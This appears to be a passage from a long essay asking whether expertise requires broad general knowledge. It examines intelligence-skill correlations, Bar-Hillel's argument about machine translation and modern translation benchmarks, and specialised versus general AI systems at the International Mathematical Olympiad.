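The evidence so far comes from unusual people. In the general population, people who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others, which may seem to favour the idea of a shared foundation.

Intelligence also predicts job performance, even after long experience, according to Hambrick and colleagues, although critics argue that statistical corrections have roughly doubled some of the published correlations. The evidence is less clear for games and music. Burgoyne (2016) combined the available studies of chess and found an average correlation of 0.24 between cognitive ability and skill. Numerical ability mattered most (0.35) and visuospatial ability, surprisingly, mattered least (0.13). Hambrick and colleagues give a slightly lower average, 0.22 across 19 studies, and a later correction to the figures for strong and weak players.

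The table shows how skill correlates with fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, at different levels. All the figures are from Hambrick and colleagues.

| Skill | Lower levels | Higher levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | 0.33 (unranked players) | 0.10 (ranked players) |
| Go, choosing the best move | 0.21 (beginners), 0.33 (intermediate players) | 0.27 (experts), 0.18 (professionals) |
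| Musical achievement | 0.25 (high-school band members) | 0.24 (university students), 0.12 (music institute students) |

The data don't really establish that intelligence helps people to learn and then matters less, though they could be read that way. The ranked chess players were nearly all adults and the unranked ones nearly all children, and the studies measured their skill in different ways. The Go study tested 263 players but only 20 professionals, and the differences between the levels could easily have been due to chance. In two small studies of elite Go players, the average IQ was about 93, about 8 points lower than in the comparison groups, but the players had also had less schooling.

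Researchers disagree about how much weight to give such findings. Ullén, Hambrick and Mosing (2015), in *Rethinking Expertise*, write that researchers broadly agree that expertise takes long practice but have long disagreed about the rest. Wai (2014) wants to replace the slogan that experts are "made, not born" with "born, then made". Ackerman (2013) also defends the importance of talent, but stresses that tests can't reliably predict who will reach the top.

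A correlation between ability and skill doesn't show whether the ability is necessary. Suppose the correlation between IQ and chess skill is 0.22 and both follow a normal curve. A player with an IQ of 70 is two standard deviations below average in IQ, so we would expect him to be only 2 × 0.22 = 0.44 standard deviations below average in chess. About a third of such players would be better than the average player. This is only an illustration, because it extends the trend to people whom the studies hardly included. But if a high IQ were necessary for good chess, there would be no such players. To refute necessity, one looks for people with high skill and low ability, and a single genuine case is enough, whatever the correlation.

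A trait can also be necessary for a skill without correlating with it, if everyone in the study has the trait. Chess players need a heart, for example, but having one doesn't correlate with chess rating. Everyone in these samples presumably had common sense, so even a correlation of zero among grandmasters would not show that chess players can do without it.

### Expertise as a store of separate patterns

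The philosopher Daniel Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, argues that human experts are mostly narrow. He is replying to David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, who hold that real intelligence does "more with less" by applying a few general ideas to many problems, as physicists apply the inverse square law to gravity, light and sound. Kilov thinks this describes very little of what experts do. In his view, experts have stored a huge number of patterns specific to their domain, each with its own response, and they look flexible because they rarely face a situation that is really new to them. He concludes that a large enough collection of specialised AI systems, an "archipelago of experts", would count as general intelligence.

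Much of his evidence concerns transfer, the use of a skill outside the setting where someone learned it. Neurologists diagnose heart cases poorly. Radiologists, who search images for a living, were no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture (Elizabeth Krupinski, who helped run that experiment, later worked on the pigeons). Surgeons' years of practice did not predict their scores on a keyhole surgery simulator, though this may be due as much to the simulator as to the surgeons.

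Experts can also do badly when something changes inside their own field. The more expert bridge players were, the more trouble they had adapting to arbitrary new rules, and experienced accountants struggled more than novices to apply a tax law that replaced an old one. Chess masters remember positions from real games far better than beginners do, but most of that advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random.

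The findings are more mixed than this implies. In later work on random chess positions, Gobet and Herbert Simon found that stronger players kept a small but consistent advantage. Kilov also cites experiments in which chess players missed the best solution to a puzzle because a familiar one came to mind, and says that less experienced players were less affected. But in one of those studies, Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Gobet found that the stronger players among their experts were less prone to the error. This suggests that storing more patterns doesn't by itself make players more rigid.

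His example from Kasparov's career is also weaker than he suggests. In 1998 Kasparov drew 3–3 with an opponent he had beaten 4–0 a month earlier. Both players had computers to help them in the drawn match, and Kasparov said the machine had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. That is plausible, but six games is a small sample. Giving everyone a calculator would also level a contest in mental arithmetic, but it would not show that the winner had been good only at arithmetic.

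Kilov says something similar about scientific creativity. A scientist's most influential paper is as likely to come early in the sequence of her papers as late, so luck may play a large part in a run of breakthroughs. He compares this to ten thousand people who each toss a coin twenty times, and says about ten of them will get fifteen or more heads. The true figure is about 207, so lucky streaks are more common than he thinks. But the comparison includes only people who are already tossing coins, so it doesn't show what a person needs to know to have any chance of writing an influential paper.

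The most serious gap in this evidence is that skills can be separate and still share a common base. A neurologist and a cardiologist may be unable to do each other's work and still both depend on what they learned at medical school and, before that, at home. When expertise fails to transfer, that shows that knowledge of one field isn't enough for another, but not that someone could master either field without that earlier learning.

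Kilov does not deny that people sometimes carry an idea from one field to another, and his sources show that they do so readily with help. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked people how to destroy a tumour with rays that would also damage the healthy tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some participants had first read about a general who captured a fortress by splitting his army and sending small groups along different roads. In one experiment, only 3 of 15 people who had read the story found the answer when nobody told them it was relevant. When people were told to use the story, everyone found the answer in one experiment and 76% found at least part of it in another.

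Ceci, Rosenblum and de Bruyn report a similar result in *A day at the stock market*. People did not apply their racetrack knowledge to an unfamiliar situation until someone showed them the similarities. Such a hint would not help AlphaFold or a pigeon. It helps people because they understand what they are told and can see how it applies. They bring that ability to every field they enter, even if they seldom use it unprompted.

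## Whether translation needs knowledge of the whole world

Translators seem to use this wider understanding all the time. Translation, unlike chess, is an open domain, since a novel may mention a playpen on one page and a mortgage on the next. This makes translation a good candidate for a domain that needs a foundation as broad as ordinary human thought, if any domain does.

### Bar-Hillel's argument

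The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was one of the first people to work full time on machine translation, and came to think that fully automatic, high-quality translation was "just a dream". *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) bases the argument on a very short story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it, followed by the sentence "The box was in the pen."

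Suppose "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. A French translator has to choose between *stylo* and *parc*. Every competent reader of English picks the playpen without noticing the alternative, but Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could make that choice.

The mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested in 1949 that a computer could settle a word's meaning by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers because they bring knowledge to those words. In this case, they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are, so they can tell which kind of pen could hold a toy box.

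Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually answered that somebody could give the machine this knowledge too. He thought that hopeless. The next sentence would require some other fact, so the machine would need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary. No encyclopedia would be long enough, because people know endlessly many facts. Anyone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People work these things out when they need them, and a machine would have to do the same, but nobody had a serious proposal for how.

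Bar-Hillel argues that good translation requires knowledge of the world, with no limit that anyone can set beforehand, and that a machine can't have such knowledge. His argument needs both claims, and the first is a little weaker than it sounds. Every fact may be needed to translate some sentence, but any one sentence requires only some facts, and a translator who has never heard of a playpen can look it up. The argument therefore supports the need for a base of knowledge broad enough to deal with whatever turns up, which is still close to a coextensive foundation.

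Margaret Masterman (1959), who ran a language research group in Cambridge, answered an early version of the paper. She pointed out that Bar-Hillel could construct as many such sentences as he liked, so it made sense to find what they had in common and deal with that. But she was defending "reasonably idiomatic" translation, a lower standard than his.

Bar-Hillel admitted he had no idea how often such sentences occur. He was ready to believe that a whole scientific article might contain none. But he argued that as long as they occur sometimes, anyone who promises translations as good as a qualified human translator's will need a person to correct the machine's output.

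He also expected partial success to mislead people. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible English versions. If a program settles all but four words, and each of those has three possible translations left, only 3⁴ = 81 versions remain. The job looks almost finished, but the remaining choices are the hard ones, and he thought they would take many times the effort of the rest.

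He worried about dictionaries for a single field for a related reason. A Russian word may almost always have the same English translation in chemistry papers. When it means something else, the program produces a sensible but wrong sentence, and even the person checking it may not notice. MYCIN's advice for the cholera patient was dangerous in much the same way.

### Learning from pairs of sentences

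In the 1980s some researchers tried to give translation programs encyclopedic knowledge of the world, using large catalogues of concepts built by hand or automatically (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *The Box is in the Pen*). The approach that replaced theirs mostly did without explicit knowledge of the world. Its developers collected millions of sentences that people had already translated and let a program learn from the sentences and their translations.

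In the neural version, a network reads the English sentence *s* and the French words produced so far, and gives each French word a probability of coming next. A translation with the words *t*₁ to *t*ₙ then gets the score

score = (1/*n*) × [log *p*(*t*₁ | *s*) + log *p*(*t*₂ | *t*₁, *s*) + … + log *p*(*t*ₙ | *t*₁ … *t*ₙ₋₁, *s*)]

Training adjusts the network so that the translations people wrote get higher scores. If "toy" and "playpen" often occur near each other, the network may learn to favour *parc* when the text mentions toys, without being given the size of a playpen. This is roughly Weaver's proposal, with far more examples than he could have used.

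It worked well enough that in 2018 Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft claimed "human parity" for translating news from Chinese into English. Bilingual raters had scored translations by the machine and by professionals, and the difference in scores was not statistically significant.

Antonio Toral and colleagues reassessed the claim later that year. About half of the Chinese test sentences were themselves translations from English, and translated text tends to be simpler than original text. When the researchers counted only sentences first written in Chinese, the human translations were better. Professional translators also distinguished human from machine translations more clearly than non-experts did. The Microsoft raters had also judged each sentence separately, so they could easily have missed a pronoun that referred to the wrong thing in an earlier sentence. The system was evidently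 good, but the original test overstated its quality.

### Sentences that need knowledge of the world

A sample of news articles may contain very few sentences like Bar-Hillel's, so some researchers have written tests consisting only of such sentences. In a study first published in 2020, Jie He and colleagues had linguists write 600 pairs of short Chinese sentences. Both sentences in a pair contain the same ambiguous word or structure, but a reader with common sense would interpret it differently in each. One Chinese word, for example, can mean an attack on an enemy position or an effort to crack a research problem. Professional translators then supplied a right and a wrong English version of every sentence. A system passes an item if it gives the right version the higher score.

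The researchers trained two systems on nine million sentence pairs. The older type of network got 55.5% of the items right and a transformer got 60.1%, where guessing would give 50%. The transformer's score overstates its ability. In 69% of the test pairs, it got one sentence right and the other wrong, as a system would if it gave a word the same reading in both. These figures imply that it got both sentences right in about 26% of the pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing.

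The transformer's accuracy generally rose as the training data grew from one million to nine million pairs, and it showed no sign of levelling off, so more pairs might have been enough.

In *Wino-X*, Emelin and Sennrich (2021) tested systems trained on much more data. They used Winograd schemas, such as "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but if we change "large" to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. English uses the same pronoun either way, but in German a trophy (*Trophäe*) is feminine and a suitcase (*Koffer*) is masculine, so the translator has to work out which one is too large to choose the right pronoun. For *CRoW* (2023), a later collection of tests, annotators read such sentences and wrote down the common-sense knowledge that settles what "it" means.

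Emelin and Sennrich tested three systems for each of three languages, again by checking which of two translations scored better. All nine performed at chance, including one trained on 539 million sentence pairs (some of them machine-made). Bilingual people got 84% to 88% right on a sample of 100 items per language. Some of their errors probably came from flaws in the test, because the researchers had used Google Translate to produce the translations.

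The systems tended to choose whichever pronoun was more common in their training data, especially in German and Russian, and words like "large" and "small" had little effect on their choices. Further training on sentences from the same collection, with a penalty for wrong pronouns, raised accuracy to 59% in French, 56% in German and 53% in Russian.

For each language, one of the three systems had first trained on a lot of ordinary text in many languages. It did no better than the others, so a broader base doesn't automatically help. The larger version of XLM-R, a separate language model also trained on text in many languages, scored about 60% when it had to fill a gap in the sentence instead of translating it.

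Today's general language models are far larger. *WinoWhat* (2025) collects results on WinoGrande, the set of English sentences that Emelin and Sennrich used to build their own set.

| Test | Systems | Correct | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese to English, ambiguous sentences | Two trained on sentence pairs | 55.5% and 60.1% | not reported |
| Wino-X, English to German | Three translation systems | 50.3% to 50.9% | 84% |
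| Wino-X, English to French | Three translation systems | 49.6% to 51.1% | 88% |
| Wino-X, English to Russian | Three translation systems | 49.7% to 50.5% | 87% |
| WinoGrande, filling a gap in English | Gemma 2 27B | 83.7% | 94% |
| WinoGrande, filling a gap in English | GPT-4 | 87.5% | 94% |

The last two rows aren't directly comparable with the others because they didn't involve translation. They do suggest that general models can often work out what a sentence like the one about the trophy means, which Bar-Hillel described as a stage before translation proper. GPT-4 and Gemma 2 are also several generations old.

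A high score need not mean that a model knows about trophies and suitcases. *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (2025) notes that researchers had beaten an earlier set of Winograd schemas by fine-tuning networks on similar material, without any particular advance in common-sense reasoning. WinoGrande was meant to prevent this, but it also turned out easier than its makers expected. Translating such a test can also introduce new clues. In one item, the possible answers are beans and meat. The English sentence works grammatically with either, but a machine translation into Estonian uses a singular verb, which rules out the beans.

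*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (2025) tested twelve language models on passages where the right pronoun or word depends on another sentence. Models tended to do better when they reasoned in writing before answering, and the models that were already best gained the most. It isn't obvious why reasoning would help if the models had only memorised which words go together.

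### General models in the translation contest

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly contest on texts that are new to the systems. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports on 60 systems. The organisers used only texts first written in the source language and presented them as whole documents, which avoids two of the problems with the 2018 claim.

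Professional annotators judged translations in 15 language pairs. For most pairs, they marked the errors in each passage and scored it out of 100. For English-to-Korean and Japanese-to-Chinese, they used a more detailed scheme that sorts errors by type and severity.

The best system overall was Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older relative of the Gemini models that played chess. It beat the other systems in 14 language pairs. The contest included Chinese, Czech and Italian as well as Icelandic, Bhojpuri and Maasai, so its lead wasn't limited to languages with a huge amount of text online. Professional human translations reached the top group in only 6 of the 15 pairs. Each reference is one professional's version, so this doesn't show that the machine is better than the best translators, but it strongly suggests that machines now match accomplished practitioners on average.

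Shy-hunyuan-MT, the strongest competitor that kept to the organisers' restrictions, was a specialist. Automatic scoring ranked it first in all but one language pair, although the human judges rated it considerably lower than the leaders. Judged by the automatic scores alone, the specialist would have won.

Most teams in the contest used language models, usually fine-tuning them for translation. Developers of specialised translation systems now tend to start with a general model, though chess programs can still excel without one.

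Transcripts of speech were the hardest texts to translate, probably because the speech recognition had made mistakes. Special test sets showed that the best systems still had trouble with non-standard writing, technical terms and, in some languages, grammatical gender. Literary texts were the easiest, but the English ones were two chapters of an amateur story, so this result may not hold for published novels.

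The ranking may already be out of date. Kocmi (2026), in *WMT26 General MT shared task*, announced another round with languages such as Kazakh, Ligurian and Northern Sámi, and extra instructions on how to translate each text. Its findings had been published by November, when *Hy-MT3* (2026) cited them. For Cohere's *North Small Translate* (2026), human annotators checked one strong system on the contest's texts from 2024 and 2026. For widely used languages, the 2024 texts were nearly solved, but the 2026 texts were much harder. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two checks took place months apart with slightly different annotators.

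### The average and the rare sentence

These rankings would not have impressed Bar-Hillel much, because he had granted that machines might translate most sentences well. A contest measures average quality, and a high average can hide failures on the sentences he had in mind.

The English news, literary, speech and social media texts in the 2025 contest contained 2,414 sentences, divided into 332 passages. Suppose that one sentence in 500 requires knowledge of the world, and that a system guesses at those sentences but translates everything else perfectly. There would be about five such sentences, and the system would get two or three wrong. If each mistake lowered the passage's score by 30 points out of 100, the system's average would fall by less than a quarter of a point. The rate of one in 500 is made up, and nobody seems to know the true rate any better than Bar-Hillel did.

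Making translation contests harder helps only a little in testing whether translation needs knowledge of the world. According to *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025), the best system for each language in the 2024 contest almost always scored between 90 and 100, and top systems made almost no errors translating from English into Spanish. For 2025 the organisers used a program to pick out difficult documents. But the program predicts how well systems will translate a text, and a text can be difficult because of slang or long sentences rather than because it requires knowledge of the world. It would probably rate "The box was in the pen" as easy, even though a translator needs such knowledge to choose the right meaning of "pen".

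Such sentences are rare, but they can matter a great deal, for example in a contract or a medicine leaflet. Still, Bar-Hillel concluded too quickly from them that machine translation needs a human editor. He was comparing machines with qualified translators, who also make mistakes. In a novel with ten such sentences, someone as accurate as the bilingual raters would get one or two wrong, and a system that guesses would get about five wrong. A machine that got only one or two wrong would meet his standard. To find out whether any machine does, researchers would have to give the same hard sentences to professional translators and current general models, and have people judge the translations.

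### Which half held

Bar-Hillel seems to have been right that translators need knowledge of the world. Systems trained only on sentence pairs translated ordinary text well, but they guessed when the choice of pronoun depended on a fact such as the size of a suitcase. Training on hundreds of millions of pairs did not fix this. Today's leading systems have much broader training.

This is strong circumstantial evidence, but it isn't proof. General language models also have larger networks and far more training data than the older translation systems, so breadth may not be the only reason they do better. Earlier attempts to add breadth had mixed results. Added breadth made no difference to the systems Emelin and Sennrich tested, but Liu, Wang and colleagues found in *Revisiting Commonsense Reasoning in Machine Translation* that adding knowledge from pretrained models helped.

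He was wrong that a machine could not acquire the knowledge. He assumed that people would have to write the encyclopedia and then devise a way to draw inferences from it. Attempts to do so, such as Cyc, mostly confirmed how hard that is. But language models picked up a great deal of everyday knowledge from text that people had written for other purposes. They don't need a separate entry stating that eight chairs are fewer than nine. Their knowledge has gaps, and some of it may be little more than a sense of which words go together, but it was enough for them to reach the top of a contest judged by professionals.

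Translation is therefore the best case so far for the claim that some domains require broad knowledge. It gives less support to the Dreyfus brothers' further claim that human needs and a body are also required, since Gemini can translate without a body.

A narrow system might still be an expert translator of one kind of text, such as the scientific articles in which Bar-Hillel expected few difficult sentences. But someone would have to make sure it received only that kind of text, just as a physician had to make sure MYCIN wasn't used for patients with cholera.

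## Mathematical proof by specialised and by general systems

Nearly all of the best translation systems now start from a general language model, so it is hard to know how well a specialised one could do. In competition mathematics, specialised and general systems have both performed about as well as the best young mathematicians.

Most of the evidence comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. Contestants solve six problems in algebra, number theory, geometry and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things) over two sessions of four and a half hours each. Each problem is worth 7 points, so a perfect score is 42. The contest covers much less than mathematics as a whole, but its medals make it easy to identify the people who are good at it.

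### How AlphaGeometry finds a proof

AlphaGeometry is a Google DeepMind program that proves theorems in plane geometry. It combines a deduction engine with a small language model (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*). The engine applies fixed rules to the facts of a problem and lists everything that follows. If the list doesn't include the theorem, the language model suggests an addition to the diagram, called an auxiliary construction, and the engine tries again.

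The task is to prove that in a triangle ABC with AB = AC, the angles at B and C are equal. The engine can't do this with the facts it has, so the language model adds a point D, the midpoint of BC. The engine can then use the facts that BD = DC and that D lies on the line BC. Triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, since they share AD, so their corresponding angles are equal, including those at B and C.

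The engine also does algebra. Suppose it has derived *a* − *b* = *b* − *c* and *d* − *c* = *a* − *d*, where *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the directions of four lines. Then *a* + *c* equals both 2*b* and 2*d*, so *b* = *d*.

Choosing the construction is the difficult part, because one could add infinitely many points to any diagram. Few human proofs were available in a form a program could learn from, so the team generated its own. They had the engine draw conclusions from random diagrams and then trace each conclusion back to the facts it depended on. One diagram might contain a triangle ABC, the point H where the altitudes from B and C meet, and the feet of those altitudes, D and E. The engine finds that AH is perpendicular to BC. One can state this result without D and E, but the proof uses them, so the language model learns to suggest them as constructions.

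This produced 100 million different proofs, about 9 million of them with constructions. The team trained the language model from scratch on only these proofs, with a vocabulary of 757 symbols. Its training included nothing about the world, or even about the rest of mathematics.

### Its score beside human medallists

Trinh and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry on 30 IMO geometry problems from 2000 onwards. The medallists' averages in the table come from Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*.

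| Solver | Problems solved (out of 30) |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4, writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Deduction engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with constructions suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with rules for constructions written by people | 18 |
| Average bronze medallist | 19.3 |
| Average silver medallist | 22.9 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| Average gold medallist | 25.9 |

The comparison with people is approximate. A student who scored 4 points out of 7 counts as having solved 0.57 of a problem, while AlphaGeometry gets no partial credit. The students also worked from ordinary-language statements under time pressure, whereas people had translated the problems into a formal language for the program.

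AlphaGeometry's engine solved eleven more problems with its small specialised language model than it did alone, but only one more with GPT-4, which had far more knowledge of the world.

The engine verifies each step of a proof. The coach of the United States team also marked AlphaGeometry's solutions to the 2000 and 2015 problems and recommended full marks. But *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) warns that mistakes in AlphaGeometry's code may have led to some erroneous proofs, so the score of 25 may be slightly too high.

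A bigger limitation is that the 30 problems were only those AlphaGeometry's formal language could express. Chervonyi and colleagues count 50 geometry problems in all at the IMO from 2000 to 2024, after splitting some in two. AlphaGeometry solved 27 of these, and the bronze medallists' average was 27.1. If the domain is olympiad geometry as contestants understand it, AlphaGeometry was good but well below gold-medal standard.

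Other researchers found that a program may not need a language model. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) combined fixed deduction rules with Wu's method, an older technique that turns geometry into polynomial equations, and solved 21 of the 30 problems. The 2025 paper on heuristic constructions introduced HAGeo, a program that adds points by rules of thumb. It solved 28, and a gold medallist checked its proofs by hand. Even adding points at random solved 25.

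The random result doesn't prove that AlphaGeometry's language model was useless, because success also depends on the engine and on how many constructions a program has time to try. But HAGeo did better than the average gold medallist on these problems by following rules that people wrote. Like Deep Blue, it is evidence against the claim that expertise requires a general ability to learn.

### Starting from a pretrained model

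AlphaGeometry 2 has a faster engine than its predecessor and a richer formal language, which covers 88% of the IMO's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 66%. It solved 42 of the 50 problems, just above the gold medallists' average of 40.9.

AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem at the 2024 IMO, which concerns a triangle ABC and the centre I of the circle that touches its three sides. Contestants would typically have used trigonometry or complex numbers. AlphaGeometry 2 added one point E on the line BI so that the angle AEB is a right angle. This created two pairs of similar triangles, and the engine deduced the rest of the proof. Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected that year's problems, gave the proof full marks.

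AlphaGeometry 2's language models share the architecture of Gemini, Google's general model, but not necessarily its knowledge. The team trained some of them from scratch on about 300 million generated theorems. They also took a model with 3.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that had already been trained on public mathematical datasets, and fine-tuned it on the same geometry data.

The pretrained model made fewer errors at the start of its geometry training, but the model trained from scratch caught up after about 200 billion tokens (symbols or pieces of words). On the 50 IMO problems, the pretrained model did about as well as models of the same size or smaller that were trained from scratch. Using geometry data in English rather than the formal language also made little difference.

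Pretraining did help in one way. The pretrained model suggested slightly different constructions, and combining it with the other models raised the number of problems solved. A model that the team trained on diagrams as well as text was no better on its own, but it helped the others in the same way. The benefit therefore probably came from the variety of models rather than from any particular mathematical knowledge in the pretrained one.

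The journal version of *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* reports that a system with the first AlphaGeometry's set-up and a single search solved 38 of the 50 problems. That set-up apparently used only models trained from scratch. If so, a system whose language model knew only geometry solved more problems across olympiad geometry than the average silver medallist (33.9).

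This comparison is direct evidence that a model doesn't need broader training first, and it is unusual because the same team trained both models on the same geometry data. But the pretrained model was broad only within mathematics, so the experiment doesn't test the value of common sense. The team could also generate as much geometry data as they wanted, and a head start that disappears after 200 billion tokens could still matter a great deal in a field with only a few thousand examples.

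People also helped AlphaGeometry 2 by translating the problems into formal language. Chervonyi and colleagues say this takes considerable background knowledge and skill, because the translator sometimes has to restate a problem or resolve an ambiguity. Gemini correctly translated 33 of the 44 problems they gave it. The translations served much the same purpose as MYCIN's case summaries, except that MYCIN's human competitors worked from the same summaries. AlphaGeometry 2 is a sound counterexample to the strong form of the dependence claim if the domain is proving theorems that someone has already stated formally, but not if the domain includes reading the original question.

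### AlphaProof's broader base

AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, works on algebra, number theory and combinatorics. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language with a program that checks every step (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*).

Suppose the goal is to prove that there is a prime number larger than *n*. AlphaProof receives the facts and goals that Lean currently lists, and suggests a step. Lean rejects the step if it is invalid, and updates the list if it is valid. A good step here is to let *p* be the smallest prime factor of *n*! + 1, where *n*! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *n*. Dividing *n*! + 1 by any number from 2 to *n* leaves a remainder of 1, so *p* must be larger than *n*.

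Lean also allows AlphaProof to be rewarded without a human marker. AlphaProof loses one point for each step, so shorter proofs score higher. If a step splits the goal into several parts, only the part with the longest proof counts. For example, if one step creates two parts that take 3 and 7 more steps, the score is −1 − 7 = −8. AlphaProof learns only from proofs and disproofs that Lean has accepted, in a loop modelled on AlphaZero's learning from its own games.

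Its training was much broader than AlphaGeometry's:

1. A network with 3 billion parameters trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text.
2. It then learned from about 300,000 steps in proofs that people had written in Lean.
3. Finally, it tried to prove or disprove about 80 million formal problems, which a specially trained version of Gemini had produced from about a million problems in ordinary language. Mistranslated problems were still useful, since AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove those too.

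Hubert and colleagues call the first stage an essential foundation, because so few proofs exist in Lean. That is plausible, but testing it would require training another AlphaProof without that stage. It is also unclear how broad the text was. They mostly describe it as code and mathematics, but refer to "a broad web corpus" when discussing whether old solutions could have leaked into the training. The text certainly covered much more than geometry, though probably much less than a general language model's training data.

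Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems from the 2024 IMO and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved three of the four, including the hardest in the contest, which only five contestants solved. Myers and the mathematician Timothy Gowers marked the proofs by the IMO's rules, and Lean had already checked AlphaProof's. The score is therefore well verified, but AlphaProof took two to three days over each problem, and experts had translated the problem statements by hand.

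AlphaProof also had help from a general model, Gemini, while it worked. Some problems require an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini suggested 500 possible answers to each. AlphaProof quickly disproved about 99% of the wrong answers for one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for the hardest. Gemini also wrote variations on the problems, and AlphaProof trained on these until it could solve the originals.

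AlphaProof's IMO result is not a clean counterexample, because a broad system contributed during the contest. Without those variations, AlphaProof still solved 43.7% of 258 past IMO problems that experts had stated in Lean, by searching for proofs for an average of 12 hours per problem on one of Google's AI chips. Training on variations raised this to 58.3%, but used about a thousand times as much computing.

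Even with the variations, AlphaProof solved only about 20% of the combinatorics problems, compared with over 70% in algebra and in number theory. Combinatorics problems are often written as stories, such as one from 2024 about a snail crossing a board with hidden monsters, which experts spent more than a day trying to state in Lean. AlphaProof probably had less good material to learn from in combinatorics, because in a test on IMO problems, Gemini translated only a third of the combinatorics problems correctly, compared with 81% of the algebra problems. This is a simpler explanation for the low score than a lack of everyday understanding, though such understanding may help with these problems.

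### General models at the olympiad

In 2024, general models were still poor at olympiad geometry. Chervonyi and colleagues report that OpenAI's o1 and a reasoning version of Gemini solved none of their 50 problems. At the 2025 IMO, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google DeepMind (2025) says that the IMO's coordinators marked its work by the same criteria as the students'.

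OpenAI announced the same score for one of its models, which had solved the same five problems (Willison, 2025). But Google followed the IMO's rules for such entries and OpenAI did not, according to the press report *Gemini Deep Think learns math, wins gold medal at International Math Olympiad*. OpenAI's score may well be right, but it doesn't have the same standing as one the coordinators certified.

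| System | Result | Who checked it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 of 30 past geometry problems | Its own engine, and the US team's coach for two years' problems |
| AlphaProof with AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 of 42 points, IMO 2024 | Gowers and Myers, and Lean for AlphaProof's proofs |
| Gemini Deep Think | 35 of 42 points, IMO 2025 | The IMO's coordinators |
| OpenAI's model | 35 of 42 points, IMO 2025 | Not certified by the IMO |

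Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* examined the version of Deep Think that Google released to the public. It found the model better than before at using background knowledge and calculating precisely, but limited in creativity and sometimes unreliable in its citations. Google paid for the evaluation, but the mixed findings don't suggest that this influenced them.

Researchers have since used general models on open research problems, where claims are harder to check because nobody has an official solution. A specialist has to read the argument, or somebody has to translate it into a formal language such as Lean. Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so a person still has to confirm that the statement means what the mathematician intended. Until someone has checked the proof in one of these ways, a company's announcement of a new theorem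 should count for much less than a certified olympiad score.

Breadth could also matter more in research. Hubert and colleagues point out that competition problems use a fixed set of concepts, while research mathematicians also invent new ones and have to judge which are interesting. An olympiad medal doesn't show that the winner, whether a person or a program, can do this.

### Two routes to one expertise

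Both specialised and general systems solved the geometry problem from the 2025 IMO. HAGeo used deduction rules and rules of thumb about geometry, and solved it in less than 20 seconds once it had a formal statement. Gemini Deep Think and OpenAI's model solved it after training on text about nearly everything.

If a system without a broad base can do expert work, that work doesn't require a broad base. The general models show that narrow training isn't necessary either, since they learned to solve olympiad geometry without a specialised deduction engine.

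These results also support the idea that breadth helps. Google DeepMind needed two specialised programs to cover the 2024 contest, and neither could solve the combinatorics problems. At the following year's contest, one general model solved five of the six problems. The general model is a better starting point for a system meant to handle whatever a mathematician asks.

Still, this is mainly evidence for breadth within mathematics. Someone who has studied both algebra and geometry can use one in the other, as contestants do when they solve geometry problems with complex numbers. This doesn't show that a mathematician also needs to know about everyday objects such as playpens and suitcases.

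As in translation, the general systems are also much larger. AlphaGeometry's language model has 151 million parameters, while general models usually have thousands of times as many.

Preparing AlphaProof's formal problems and training on them took about 180,000 chip-days, or nearly 500 years on a single chip. Companies rarely publish the corresponding figures for their general models. Without those figures, nobody can say whether a specialised or a general system reaches a given level of skill more cheaply.

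The press report describes the Gemini Deep Think model that won gold as specially tuned for mathematics, so its success may owe as much to that tuning as to its broad training. The two contests also had different problems, so the rise from 28 to 35 points is not a precise measure of improvement.

The language a problem is written in also affects which systems can attempt it. AlphaProof couldn't attempt the 2024 geometry problem because Lean's library lacked some of the basic concepts, such as a triangle's inscribed circle. A person could add those concepts without teaching AlphaProof anything about the wider world. A general model avoids such gaps by reading the problem in English, so some of its wider reach may come from being able to read the questions rather than from being better at proving theorems.

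## Specialised and general language models in medicine

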